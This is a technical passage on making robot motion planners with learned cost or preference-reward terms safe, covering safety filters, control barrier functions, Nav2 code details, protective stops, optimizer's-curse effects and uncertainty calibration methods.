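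The filter keeps a trajectory if the car could follow the first part of it and still continue safely from there. Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s towards a stationary car 15 m ahead and will replan in 0.2 seconds. A candidate trajectory that holds that speed for several seconds would end in a crash. But the car covers only 2 m before it replans, and braking at 5 m/s² would then stop it within another 10 m, so the filter can keep the candidate. With a gap of 11 m, it would have to remove it. A filter that required the whole trajectory to be collision-free would reject the candidate in both cases.

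The learned score still matters for safety. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed the time to collision from the network's inputs, the collision measure in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.055. The other cars replayed recorded drives and couldn't react, so some of these collisions might not have happened on a road. The team also left out recordings with lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic well.

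DWB, Nav2's successor to DWA, can filter candidates too. Nav2's overview page *DWB Controller* explains that the planner adds up scores from plugins called critics. A learned term would be one more critic. The obstacle critic can also reject a candidate. In *base_obstacle.cpp*, a trajectory is illegal if any of its points lies off the map, in an occupied cell, in a cell too close to an obstacle for the robot to fit, or in a cell with no map information. Another critic applies a similar test along the robot's outline. The planner drops illegal candidates whatever their other scores, and reports an error if no legal ones remain.

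A developer can disable this protection by accident. In Nav2's *dwb_local_planner.cpp*, the planner skips any critic with a weight of 0, so setting the obstacle critic's weight to 0 to remove its soft cost also removes its veto. A very small positive weight would keep the veto.

Negative costs cause a different problem. The planner uses −1 to mean that it hasn't found a legal candidate yet, and it treats any other negative total the same way. Suppose a learned reward brings the total costs of three candidates to 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9, in that order. The planner correctly replaces 0.5 with −0.2, but then replaces −0.2 with 0.9 and follows the worst candidate. If the −0.2 comes last, the planner reports that it found no legal trajectory. A learned critic for DWB should therefore never return a negative cost. Clipping the reward to between −1 and 1 and subtracting it from 1 would ensure this.

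The veto also covers only the simulated trajectory. A candidate that ends at full speed just short of a wall is not vetoed, so the obstacle critic doesn't replace DWA's braking test.

### Limiting the damage to the original objective

Removing unsafe candidates doesn't bring the robot to its goal. For MPC, Milios and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that replaces the objective with a learning objective and adds a constraint to bound the loss on the original one. Their own method uses a similar constraint to restore the convergence that an added term can destroy. At control step k, the planner can minimise any objective, including one with a learned term, as long as its plan satisfies

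J(plan) ≤ B(k)

where J is the original cost. After each step, the controller lowers the bound. The loosest value that the method allows is

B(k+1) = J(chosen plan) − ζ · ℓ

where ℓ is the stage cost of the step just executed and ζ is a number between 0 and 1. Under the usual terminal conditions, the shifted plan costs at most J − ℓ, so it always meets the new bound. The planner therefore never runs out of permitted plans, and the original cost of its plans falls at every step until the robot arrives. The proof doesn't use the planner's objective, so it holds for any learned term and any λ.

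The robot that waited forever, 1.8 m from its goal, shows the effect. If it covers 0.3 m per step, setting off at once costs 8.2, and waiting one step first costs 11.4. With ζ = 0.5, choosing to wait sets the next bound at 11.4 − 0.5 × 3.24 = 9.8. Waiting again would cost 11.4, which exceeds that bound, so the robot has to set off.

This also limits how long the robot can give way. A plan that waits five steps for a pedestrian before setting off has a cost of 24.4, so the robot can choose it only if the bound is still that high. Once the robot has chosen a lower-cost plan, the bound is too low for a long wait, even if someone then appears at the door. An engineer could raise the bound again for each new person. The robot would still converge if the bound were raised a finite number of times, but in a busy corridor new people may keep appearing indefinitely.

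The extra computation is modest because the solver has only one more inequality to satisfy and can start from the shifted plan, which already satisfies it.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes safety with a single number. The function h is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and every command has to satisfy

h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −δ · h(current state),  with 0 < δ ≤ 1

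In one step, h can decrease by at most a fraction δ of its value, so if it starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative.

Vu and Liu (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined such a function with MPPI on a robot that walks with a person. Their function is

h = (x/a)² + (y/b)² − 1

where x and y give the robot's position relative to the person, so h is zero on an ellipse around them. The next table takes a = 1 m, the value from their training, and steps of 0.1 seconds. It shows how fast the robot may approach a stationary person from straight ahead.

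| Distance | h | Fastest approach, δ = 0.5 | Fastest approach, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.25 | 2.25 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.44 | 0.95 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.21 | 0.49 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vu and Liu chose δ = 0.5. A smaller δ makes the robot slow down earlier and leaves fewer motions for the learned term to rank.

The condition protects people only if the robot can always obey it. A robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 0.9 m to stop from 0.95 m/s, so it could not obey the limits for δ = 0.5. Its barrier function would have to include its speed. For an obstacle straight ahead, the distance minus v²/(2b) works, where v is the speed and b is the maximum braking deceleration, because full braking stops this quantity from falling. Requiring it to stay at or above zero is the same as DWA's braking test. Milios and colleagues point out that for more complicated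 machines, it is hard to find a barrier function that is valid over a large range of states.

The companion robot applies the condition at two points. While MPPI scores its rollouts, it adds 5,000 times the amount by which a rollout misses the condition. At the controller's temperature of 1, missing it by 0.01 adds 50 to the cost, which leaves the rollout with practically no weight. The average of the rollouts can still violate the condition, so a small optimisation then finds the closest command to that average that satisfies it:

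minimise ½ ‖u − u_MPPI‖²  subject to the barrier condition

If MPPI commands an approach at 0.8 m/s from 1.1 m away, this step reduces the speed to about 0.49 m/s. Vu and Liu treat the problem as a quadratic program, which needs linear constraints. This condition is quadratic in the command, so their program presumably uses a linear approximation. That would be conservative, because h is convex and never lies below its tangent. In the example, it would reduce the speed to 0.48 m/s.

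The controller ran at about 100 Hz on the robot's own computer, with 2,000 rollouts per cycle. The barrier covers only the person the robot accompanies, and all other obstacles are still handled by a soft cost. The learned component chooses where the robot should walk relative to the person and adds nothing to MPPI's cost, so the experiments test the barrier but not its interaction with a learned cost term.

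In 50 simulated trials among fixed and moving obstacles, the robot succeeded in 86%, compared with 62% for the best of four alternatives. The alternatives also lacked the robot's flexible choice of position, so the barrier's share of the improvement is unknown. Some failures occurred because the robot kept its distance, got trapped among obstacles and lost the person it was following. In a separate test, the success rate fell from 81% with five pedestrians to 26% with 20. Vu and Liu explain that avoiding so many people pushed the robot away from its companion.

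### The predictive safety filter

A predictive safety filter needs no formula for h that covers every state. It takes the command that a planner proposes and searches for an escape plan that begins with it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed it for reinforcement learning, but it works with any source of commands. At every step the filter solves an MPC problem with the usual constraints and a terminal safe set, but with a different objective:

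minimise ‖u(0) − u_proposed‖

The filter then sends u(0) to the robot. If the proposed command can begin a plan that ends in the safe set, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter picks the closest command that can.

Suppose the example robot is driving at 0.6 m/s towards a wall 0.5 m away, and the planner commands a speed of 0.7 m/s by the end of the next 0.2-second cycle. The robot would cover 0.13 m in that cycle and another 0.49 m while stopping, a total of 0.62 m, so it would hit the wall. At 0.615 m/s the two distances add up to just under 0.5 m, so the filter reduces the command to that speed.

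The rest of the plan is the backup trajectory. At a later step the full problem may have no solution, because the terminal controller must keep the robot within its constraints but need not keep it in the terminal set. The filter then solves the problem with a horizon one step shorter, which the rest of the last plan always solves. It can keep shortening the horizon until the robot reaches the terminal set, where the terminal controller takes over. With a perfect model, the robot never violates a constraint.

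Models have errors, so the filter tightens the constraints towards the end of the plan. With the settings in Wabersich and Zeilinger's example, the permitted range shrinks by 20% at the tenth step and by 38% at the twentieth. Under the same settings, a robot with a 0.5 m/s speed limit would have to end its backup plan at 0.31 m/s or slower, even if it could safely go faster.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for any amount of tightening, some level of model error is small enough for the filter to work. If the first problem has a solution and the error stays below this level with a given probability, the robot satisfies its constraints at all times with at least that probability. The proof also assumes that some feedback controller could steer the robot back towards a nearby planned trajectory, and that the model's error bounds don't change abruptly from one state to the next. The proof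 gives no number for the permissible error. They suggest lowering the error limit until every run in a sample of simulations satisfies the constraints, so in practice the guarantee depends partly on simulation.

Their own test was a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With the filter, a simple learning program managed this after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds, and never broke the limit. The program did break the limit when it ran without the filter.

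The filter solves an MPC problem in every cycle, in addition to the planner's own computation. An MPC planner that already has the same constraints, model and terminal set would gain little from it. A planner like HALO's version of DWA, which has no obstacle cost, would gain much more if the filter had its own way of measuring distances.

### Recovering from a violated constraint

The filter fails when its problem has no solution, which tends to happen when the robot most needs the filter. If a person steps inside the minimum distance, the robot's current state already violates the constraint, so no plan can satisfy it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, therefore add an optimisation that always has a solution. It lets plans exceed the constraints and looks for the one with the smallest total excess, or slack. The filter then relaxes each constraint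 by the amount that plan exceeds it, and searches for the closest command as before.

Minimising the slack isn't enough to bring the robot back within the constraints, because each new plan could need as much slack as the last. The method prevents this by making the constraints stricter at later steps of the plan. Suppose the required distance grows by 1 cm per step, and the plan falls 20 cm short at its third step. One cycle later, that moment is the second step of the new plan, where the required distance is 1 cm shorter, so the plan falls only 19 cm short.

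The slack at the end of the horizon measures how far an ordinary control barrier function is from its safe range. If this final slack has a large enough weight, the smallest total excess is itself a control barrier function, and the robot returns to the safe set from a larger region around it. The proof assumes an accurate model and no further disturbances, and the evidence so far comes from simulations. The method adds a second optimisation to every cycle, but this optimisation depends only on the robot's current state, so it can run while the planner is still choosing a command.

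For a minimum distance to people, this kind of recovery makes sense, since the robot can back away. It can't undo a collision.

### Checking the averaged trajectory

Safe rollouts that pass a pillar on different sides can average into a path that hits it, so MPPI needs a collision check after its last step. A learned preference for one side may not solve this. Suppose the robot must turn at 0.3 rad/s or more to clear the pillar, and half of the good rollouts turn left at 0.4 rad/s while the other half turn right at the same rate. If the learned term makes the cost of the left-hand rollouts 0.3 lower, they receive 73% of the weight at Nav2's default temperature, and the robot turns left at only 0.18 rad/s. The cost difference has to reach about 0.58 before the average path clears the pillar.

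The default check is in Nav2's *optimal_trajectory_validator.hpp*. For each of the first 40 of the trajectory's 56 points, it looks up the costmap cell under the robot's centre. If a cell is occupied or too close to an obstacle for the robot to fit, the planner resets and searches again. By default, the planner retries once before reporting failure, and Nav2 can then start a recovery behaviour.

Forty lookups take almost no time, but the check is incomplete. It ignores the corners of a robot that isn't round unless the user turns on the full-outline check. It skips points outside the costmap and accepts cells with no information, which DWB's obstacle critic rejects. It also treats a walking person as a stationary obstacle.

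According to a comment in the code, collisions are highly unlikely at this stage because the obstacle critics penalise them severely. A learned critic with large enough penalties could change that. Developers can also replace the validator. Nav2's migration guide *Kilted to L-turtle* mentions checks on the margin from obstacles, the distance from the path and the robot's progress. For a robot among people, it would be sensible to add a check that it can still stop before reaching anyone.

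### When the planner and the filter disagree

A filter that changes the finished command has no information about why the planner chose it. Suppose a pedestrian is about to cross the robot's path. The learned term ranks crossing ahead of her at 0.7 m/s first, waiting second and crossing ahead at 0.5 m/s last, because a slow robot would make her stop. At 0.7 m/s the robot couldn't brake in time if she sped up, but at 0.5 m/s it could, so the filter might slow the robot to 0.5 m/s even though the learned term ranks waiting higher.

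If the planner removes the unsafe candidate before scoring, the robot waits. If a filter corrects the command afterwards, it picks the permitted speed closest to 0.7 m/s, so the robot crosses at 0.5 m/s, which is safe but is the option people like least. A robot with a preference model should therefore apply the constraints before scoring wherever possible and keep the later filter for errors the planner missed.

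Repeated conflicts between the planner and the filter can also stop the robot altogether. If the learned term favours a gap that is too narrow for the filter, the planner routes the robot through it, the filter brakes, and the next cycle begins from almost the same position with the same learned costs. Nav2's retry has a similar weakness, since the costs that led to the rejected trajectory remain when the planner searches again.

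Engineers should therefore record how often a filter intervenes and in which situations. Interventions became rarer in the pendulum test because the program updated its model of the pendulum after every attempt. A reward model with fixed weights will keep conflicting with the filter until someone retrains it or gives the planner the missing constraint.

### The independent stop

The safeguards described so far are software, and they often share a computer, a map or a position estimate with the planner. A fault in any of these can affect both the planner and its safeguard. Nav2 also has a collision monitor, which compares sensor data with zones around the robot. But a newer version of Nav2 includes a service that lets other programs switch off all these zones at once, so a mistake elsewhere in the navigation software could disable them.

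Driverless industrial vehicles therefore usually have a protective stop that bypasses the planner. A safety-rated laser scanner monitors a zone in the direction of travel, and if a person enters it, a separate safety circuit stops the vehicle. The zone has to be longer than the stopping distance, which is about 1.6 m at 1.5 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s².

ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires a system for detecting people. In the 2023 edition, this system must reach performance level d, which means averaging less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A few dozen test drives would not be enough to show that a learned reward is this reliable.

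The stop also limits what the learned term can achieve. If people prefer a robot that passes them slowly at half a metre, but that distance puts them inside the protective zone, the robot will stop each time. The planner should treat the current zone as a constraint and slow the robot early enough for it to switch to a smaller zone.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A learned cost term would probably fall outside this category as long as a conventional protective stop works without it. A trained camera model that replaced the laser scanner would be much more likely to fall inside it, although it is debatable whether "self-evolving" describes a network whose weights stay fixed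 after training.

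## How errors in the learned term reach the robot's motion

Hard constraints limit the damage an error in the learned term can do, but the error can still determine which of the permitted motions the robot makes. Its effect depends less on the model's average accuracy than on its accuracy for the few motions that score best, because the planner picks from those.

### Why the chosen motion looks better than it is

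Suppose 25 candidates have the same true cost, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, which is the one whose error is most favourable. On average, its predicted cost is about 2.0 standard deviations too low, or about 3.2 with 1,000 candidates. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

The robot loses nothing in this example, since all the candidates are equally good. If the true costs vary as much as the errors do, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real, and choosing by predicted cost still beats choosing at random. The robot does worse when the largest errors fall on bad candidates, which can happen when some candidates are unlike anything in the training data. A more thorough search can then lead to a worse choice. Suppose 1% of the candidates are unfamiliar and have a true cost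 1 point higher than the rest. The model's error has a standard deviation of 1 point for the unfamiliar candidates and 0.1 for the others. A planner with 25 candidates picks an unfamiliar one about 3% of the time, while a planner with 1,000 candidates, ten of them unfamiliar, does so about 60% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. HALO scores neighbouring arcs from mostly the same parts of the image, so its errors on them probably go in the same direction. An error shared by all the candidates doesn't change which one the planner picks. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the winning arc among 25 scores only 0.6 standard deviations too well relative to the others. But if a reflection makes every left-hand arc look safe, the robot turns left and keeps turning left for as long as the reflection stays in view.

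MPPI's averaging cancels part of the independent error. If equally good rollouts have normal errors in their total costs, with standard deviation σ, the weighted average of the errors is about σ²/τ below zero, as long as σ isn't much larger than the temperature τ. At Nav2's temperature of 0.3 and a σ of 0.1, the average is 0.03 too low, compared with 0.32 for the rollout with the lowest estimated cost out of 1,000. At a σ of 0.3, these errors grow to 0.3 and 0.97. Errors that many neighbouring rollouts share don't cancel.

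Bakshi and Bose proved that, however the errors are distributed, the planner can overestimate its gain from searching by at most σ·s, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's error across the candidates and s measures how far the planner's weights are from equal. If the planner divides its weight equally among the best k of N candidates, s = √(N/k − 1). The next table compares this limit with the overestimate from independent normal errors, in units of σ.

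| Selection | Independent normal errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 25 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| Average of the best 100 of 1,000 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Choosing the best of 1,000 rollouts reaches its worst case only when the model makes the same error on 999 of them and a very different error on the other one. Averaging over 100 rollouts would cut the effect of that one error to a hundredth. The worst case for the average, 3.0, occurs when the model overrates all 100 chosen rollouts by the same amount.

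In an additive planner, the hand-engineered cost also stops some errors in the learned reward from changing the robot's motion, depending on which action they favour. With HALO's weights, slowing down needed 0.6 points more reward than driving straight on, and turning needed 4 points more. If each action's reward had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the errors would favour slowing down by at least 0.6 points in about 8% of cycles, and would almost never favour turning by 4. The hand-engineered cost would not counteract an error that hides a person straight ahead, because it already favours driving straight on.

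### Evidence from learned world models

Most of the evidence on planners exploiting learned models concerns world models, which predict an action's outcome instead of rating the action. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as an adversarial attack on the planner's own model. They trained a network to predict the behaviour of a simulated chemical reactor, then used gradients to plan an increase in the reactor's output. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly, the reactor did not behave as predicted, and the pressure exceeded its limit.

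They addressed this by penalizing unfamiliar trajectories. They trained a second network to remove noise from recorded trajectories, and the planner penalized a plan for every change this network would make to it. On a simulated running robot, the penalty raised a sampling planner's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, although results varied by about 3,000 in both cases. A gradient-based planner failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the planners did not exploit the model and the penalty made no noticeable difference.

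In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how a plan changes as the search continues. Their main planner was the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples again around those. It repeats this for 30 rounds. They executed the plan after every round from the same starting point. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms, and the world model was DINO-WM, which predicts image features from the same DINOv2 network that HALO uses. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost began to rise after round 11, when success over 148 problems peaked at 56%. Success then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. In two other tasks, the true cost also stopped falling or rose, but success fell by only 3 or 4 percentage points.

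Tian and colleagues take the problems that a planner solves after at least one round of search, and define its adversarial rate as the share of these that its final plan fails. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. The rate was between 14% and 68% in seven of them and at most 8% in the other six. MPPI on the door task had the highest rate. The measure is somewhat harsh, because it counts a problem as solved if any one of the 30 plans succeeds. With the cross-entropy method on the door task, the rate was 52%, but even the plans from round 11, the best single round to stop at, failed about 32% of the problems that some round solved. The fall in success from 56% at round 11 to 39% at the final round is a clearer sign that longer search did harm.

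The repair, which they call a round-trip check, uses a small network that looks at two consecutive predicted states and infers the actions between them. These world models predict one state for every five actions, so the network infers only the sum of the five. If the inferred sum differs from the planned one, the plan doesn't match its own prediction. The planner then minimises

predicted cost + β · (spread of predicted costs / spread of mismatches) · mismatch

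where each spread is the standard deviation over the current candidates and β is a weight. With this penalty, success on the task with the door rose from 39% to 76%. For MPPI with another world model, it rose from 56% to 94%. The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time in the two cases that Tian and colleagues timed. It brought no significant gain for the six planners with low rates.

They also traced the worst failures to the training data. In the door task, the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. Retraining on corrected positions raised success to 82% without any check, so when a planner exploits its model, the cause may be a mistake in the dataset.

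Other recent tests found less exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted with received returns and found that every planner overestimated returns by nearly the same amount. Combining a gradient-based method with MPPI produced no larger an overestimate than sampling alone. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual returns on one task, probably because the horizon was short and the planner replanned at every step. Replanning helped in Tian and colleagues' tests too. On the door task, where each search also stopped after ten rounds, an agent that could make a second plan succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it.

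The round-trip check would not detect errors in a preference reward. A wheeled robot's planner usually computes the states from the commands with a formula, so the states and commands always match, even when the reward is wrong. But Tian and colleagues expect planners to exploit reward models in the same way.

### A direct test on preference rewards

Bakshi and Bose tested this expectation on the simulated tasks described earlier, in which MPPI planned with the exact simulator and only the reward was learned. They lowered the temperature from 3 (gentle search) to 0.01 (hard search), which made the planner favour the best-scored rollouts more strongly. The table gives the true return, where higher is better. Its last two columns show hard search with the true reward and the network that copied demonstrations without a planner.

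| Task and labels | Learned reward, gentle | Learned reward, hard | True reward, hard | No planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, 2,000 crowd labels | 480 | 262 | 980 | 412 |
| Hopping robot, 2,000 crowd labels | 468 | 356 | 396 | 502 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 707 | 504 | 1,090 | 898 |
| Drawer, 300 labels from one person | 851 | 216 | 1,090 | 898 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 950 | 436 | 1,139 | 1,111 |

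Harder search lowered the return with every learned reward in the table. The hopping robot also did worse under harder search with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and the robot fell over later. Error in the reward model therefore does not account for all of that loss. Harder search helped in another task, opening a window, at every number of labels.

With synthetic labels, the planner lifted the robot's hand into an area that the training data never covered, and the predicted return rose as the true return fell. With human labels, both the true return and the predicted return of the executed motion fell. Each plan had a high predicted return when the planner chose it, but the motion that resulted from replanning did not.

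More labels helped with the drawer, where hard search scored 948 with 2,000 synthetic labels. Labelling the planner's own behaviour also helped, and it took fewer labels. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward on 250 pairs, ran the planner with it, and then labelled 250 pairs from those runs. Hard search scored 834 with these 500 labels, compared with 504 when all 500 came from the original data.

These experiments are the closest evidence for a mobile robot, but the learned reward was the whole objective, so no hand-engineered cost opposed a badly overrated motion, as one could in an additive planner. Seneviratne and colleagues combined a learned reward with hand-engineered costs, but they didn't vary the strength of the search.

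### HALO's failures

On a real robot, errors also come from scenes that the training data cover poorly and from information the model never receives. Seneviratne and colleagues describe several such failures but don't say how often each occurred or which controller was in use.

Changes in lighting could make the robot fail to avoid obstacles in places it had driven through successfully before. But the model could also work at night and around glass and glare, so darkness alone doesn't explain the failures. The researchers often couldn't tell why the robot missed an obstacle.

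In the failure described earlier, the robot turned back into an obstacle that had left the image and saw it again too late to change course. To prevent this, the planner has to remember the obstacle. Better training on single images would not solve the problem, and a detector of unfamiliar images would give no warning, because an image of the empty floor beside an obstacle is ordinary.

The robot also made little allowance for its own width, which Seneviratne and colleagues attribute to training on robots of different sizes. If a robot 0.5 m wide passes a post with 10 cm to spare, its centre is 35 cm from the post, and a robot 0.7 m wide driving the same line would touch it. The reward model receives only an image and two velocities, so its score can't account for the robot's width. A collision check using the robot's actual outline would reject the path for the wider robot, whatever its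 reward.

The operators who drove the recorded robots also knew things the camera didn't show. In one example, the operator turned sharply left, possibly towards oncoming traffic, perhaps because of something outside the frame. A model trained to rank that turn first may learn to favour it wherever the scene looks similar.

Finally, saved versions of the model had different strengths, which the team discovered only by testing the robot. Engineers could find some of the weak spots before the robot drives by running several versions on the same recorded scenes and looking for scenes where the resulting motions differ. This comparison would miss any mistake that all the versions make.

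### Checking whether the probabilities are right

A planner can allow for errors only if it has an estimate of their size. A preference reward model gives a probability that people will prefer one option to another, and it is calibrated if these probabilities match how often people make that choice. Across all pairs where the model gives one option an 80% chance of being preferred, people should choose that option about 80% of the time.

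To measure this, engineers set aside comparisons that the model hasn't trained on and group them by predicted probability. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual summary, the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of comparisons in each group. An invented set of 200 comparisons shows the calculation:

| Comparisons | Average predicted probability | Share of people who agreed | Gap |
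|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 70 | 75% | 66% | 9 points |
| 50 | 92% | 78% | 14 points |

The calibration error is (80 × 2 + 70 × 9 + 50 × 14)/200, or about 7.5 points, and the model is overconfident. Halving its scores would change the three predictions to 55%, 63% and 77% and reduce the error to 2.3 points. The ranking of the options would stay the same, but at the same λ the learned term would have half as much influence on the robot. These measurements are imprecise because the samples are small. With 50 comparisons, the 78% has a standard error of about 6 points.

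A model can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. For example, a model that gives every pair 50% is perfectly calibrated if each option is listed first half the time, but it can't rank anything. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which tests reward models on control tasks, therefore also reports the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so it penalises both uninformative and overconfident predictions.

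HALO's labels can't be used to check whether predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice, because the labels come from a formula. Given the same operator action and the same answers, the formula always ranks any two actions the same way, so there is no human frequency to compare with a prediction of 80%. Held-out rankings from the same formula would test only how well the network reproduces the formula. The auxiliary losses are another obstacle because they change the size of the scores for reasons unrelated to people's choices. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) similarly excluded two language reward models from its calibration tests because their training method meant their outputs couldn't be used as Plackett–Luce scores.

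A team could still calibrate HALO after training by showing people pairs of its candidate motions and recording their choices. Asking several people about each pair would show how confident the model should be. In the CHOP data, two annotators agreed 79.3% of the time. If they had only two options and answered independently, on average at most about 88% of people would choose the more popular option in a pair. A model that averaged 95% confidence on such pairs would be overconfident, even if it predicted every majority choice correctly.

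The pairs should come from the planner's own candidates, as in tests of accuracy. Bakshi and Bose therefore had 100 pairs of the planner's rollouts ranked and measured the share c that the reward model ordered the same way. Under a normal distribution, sin(π(c − ½)) converts this share into a correlation. A share of 75% gives a correlation of 0.71, and 50% gives zero. The rule sets a gentler temperature as the correlation falls, and at zero the planner ignores the reward.

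When the simulator's true reward ranked the pairs, the robot opened the drawer and slid the plate in every run, and kept 86 to 94% of the return it earned without a planner. With the reward trained on human labels, the rule correctly prevented any search. A real robot has no true reward, so a person has to rank the pairs. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the reward, and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. It opened the drawer in all 10 when the other researcher ranked the pairs, or when the calculation allowed for the many ties. The people who check a reward model should therefore not be the ones who labelled its training data.

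### Ensembles and pessimistic costs

An ensemble estimates uncertainty without asking people. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a sign of error. The planner can then use a pessimistic cost,

mean of the predicted costs + k × their standard deviation

where k sets the degree of caution. Suppose five networks give a path on the left costs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and a path on the right costs of 0, 0.1, 0.9, −0.3 and 0.1. The right has the lower mean, 0.16 compared with 0.24. With k = 1, the costs become 0.56 and 0.29, and the planner goes left. With preference rewards, the planner must first subtract a reference value from each network's scores, as it should before clipping, or their arbitrary offsets would count as disagreement.

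In the drawer task with synthetic labels, a pessimistic ensemble of five networks raised the return under hard search from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened in all ten runs, but with human labels it opened in only one of ten. Networks trained on the same labels share mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. Tian and colleagues also tried penalising disagreement among five world models. Success on the door task rose from 39% to 61%, less than with the round-trip check.

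Planners for rough terrain use similar penalties. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026) adds the variance of the predicted grip, multiplied by a weight, to an MPC cost. *ProTrav* (2026) includes an uncertainty penalty in its terrain cost, with a coefficient of 1.645 for 95% confidence or 0 for no penalty. In simulation, the robot tilted less with this planner than with ordinary MPPI even with the coefficient at 0, so the penalty can't account for the whole improvement.

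### Costs based on the worst cases

A standard deviation reflects both unusually low and unusually high costs, while conditional value at risk (CVaR) depends only on the highest ones. At a level of 0.8, CVaR is the average of the worst 20% of possible costs. Suppose one patch of ground always costs 2, and another has a 90% chance of costing 1 and a 10% chance of costing 8. The second patch has the lower average, 1.7, but its CVaR is 4.5 because its worst 20% is half 8s and half 1s. A planner that minimizes CVaR therefore takes the first patch, whose CVaR is 2.

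Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, tested this on a full-size all-terrain vehicle. A network predicted a distribution of costs for each cell of a map, and MPPI planned over it. The costs came from about four hours of expert driving through inverse reinforcement learning, so this is a learned costmap but not a preference model. The vehicle drove a snowy course of about 1.4 km, with these results:

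| Cost used | Collisions | Interventions, including collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, average cost | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Learned, CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |
| Hand-designed formula on learned maps | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |

Traffic cones were not in the training data, and the network gave them too low an average cost. Using the average cost, the vehicle planned to drive through them. The network's predictions for the cones were also uncertain, so the CVaR cost was high enough to send the vehicle around them through the grass. With so few collisions, the differences could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract reports faster driving, but CVaR made driving with the same network about 6% slower, so the abstract must refer to a different baseline.

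The vehicle adjusted its caution as it drove, raising the CVaR level at high speed and lowering it when it made little progress. Lowering the level makes sense in vegetation, where the obstacle may be only tall grass. It could be dangerous among people, because a robot often slows down when someone is close. The level should therefore have a minimum near people.

CVaR also depends on the network's estimate of what could go wrong. If the network confidently misclassified a cone as grass, even the worst 20% of its predictions would look safe.

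### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction replaces the model's own estimate of its error with errors measured on separate calibration data. With n calibration examples and a permitted failure rate α, engineers sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 examples and a failure rate of 10%, this is the 90th smallest error. A new error has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than this, whatever the error distribution.

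*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) applied the method to a four-legged robot that detected chairs with a learned vision system. For 85% confidence, the planner had to enlarge every detected box by 0.73 m. Two chairs 2 m apart would then leave a gap of only 0.54 m, although the system reduced the space it treated as occupied as the robot moved. In trials on the real robot, the bound held without making the robot too cautious.

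Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, explain that the guarantee holds only on average over all situations, not in each one, and that the calibration data must resemble what the robot will meet. For example, a bound calculated from data on dry roads is not guaranteed to hold on ice. They calculate separate bounds for groups of similar images, speeds and commands, so that a planner can prefer situations with smaller errors. So far they have tested this only in simulation.

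Separate bounds for each candidate matter because adding the same margin to every learned cost would leave the candidates' order unchanged. Even with separate bounds, if the true cost of each of 25 candidates exceeds its bound 10% of the time, an average of 2.5 candidates will do so in every cycle, and the planner tends to choose those because their predicted costs are too low. A safer calibration would record the largest underestimate among all 25 candidates in each of 99 scenes. The 90th smallest of these values would then cover every candidate at once in at least 90% of new scenes.

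A preference reward raises a more basic problem, because nobody can measure the true cost of making someone step aside. People supply only comparisons, so conformal calibration has no numerical errors to sort. Conformal bounds are better suited to quantities that the robot can check later, such as where an obstacle was, how far the wheels slipped or where pedestrians went. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (Xue, Kam and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to calibrate predicted regions for pedestrians' future positions, and MPPI penalises each rollout by its probability of entering one.

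### Reducing the weight in unfamiliar scenes

Instead of making the learned term more cautious, a planner can rely on it less. One simple rule compares the features of the current camera image with those of the training images. If u is the distance to the nearest training image and u₀ is the typical distance for familiar scenes, the planner could use

λ(u) = λ · min(1, u₀/u)

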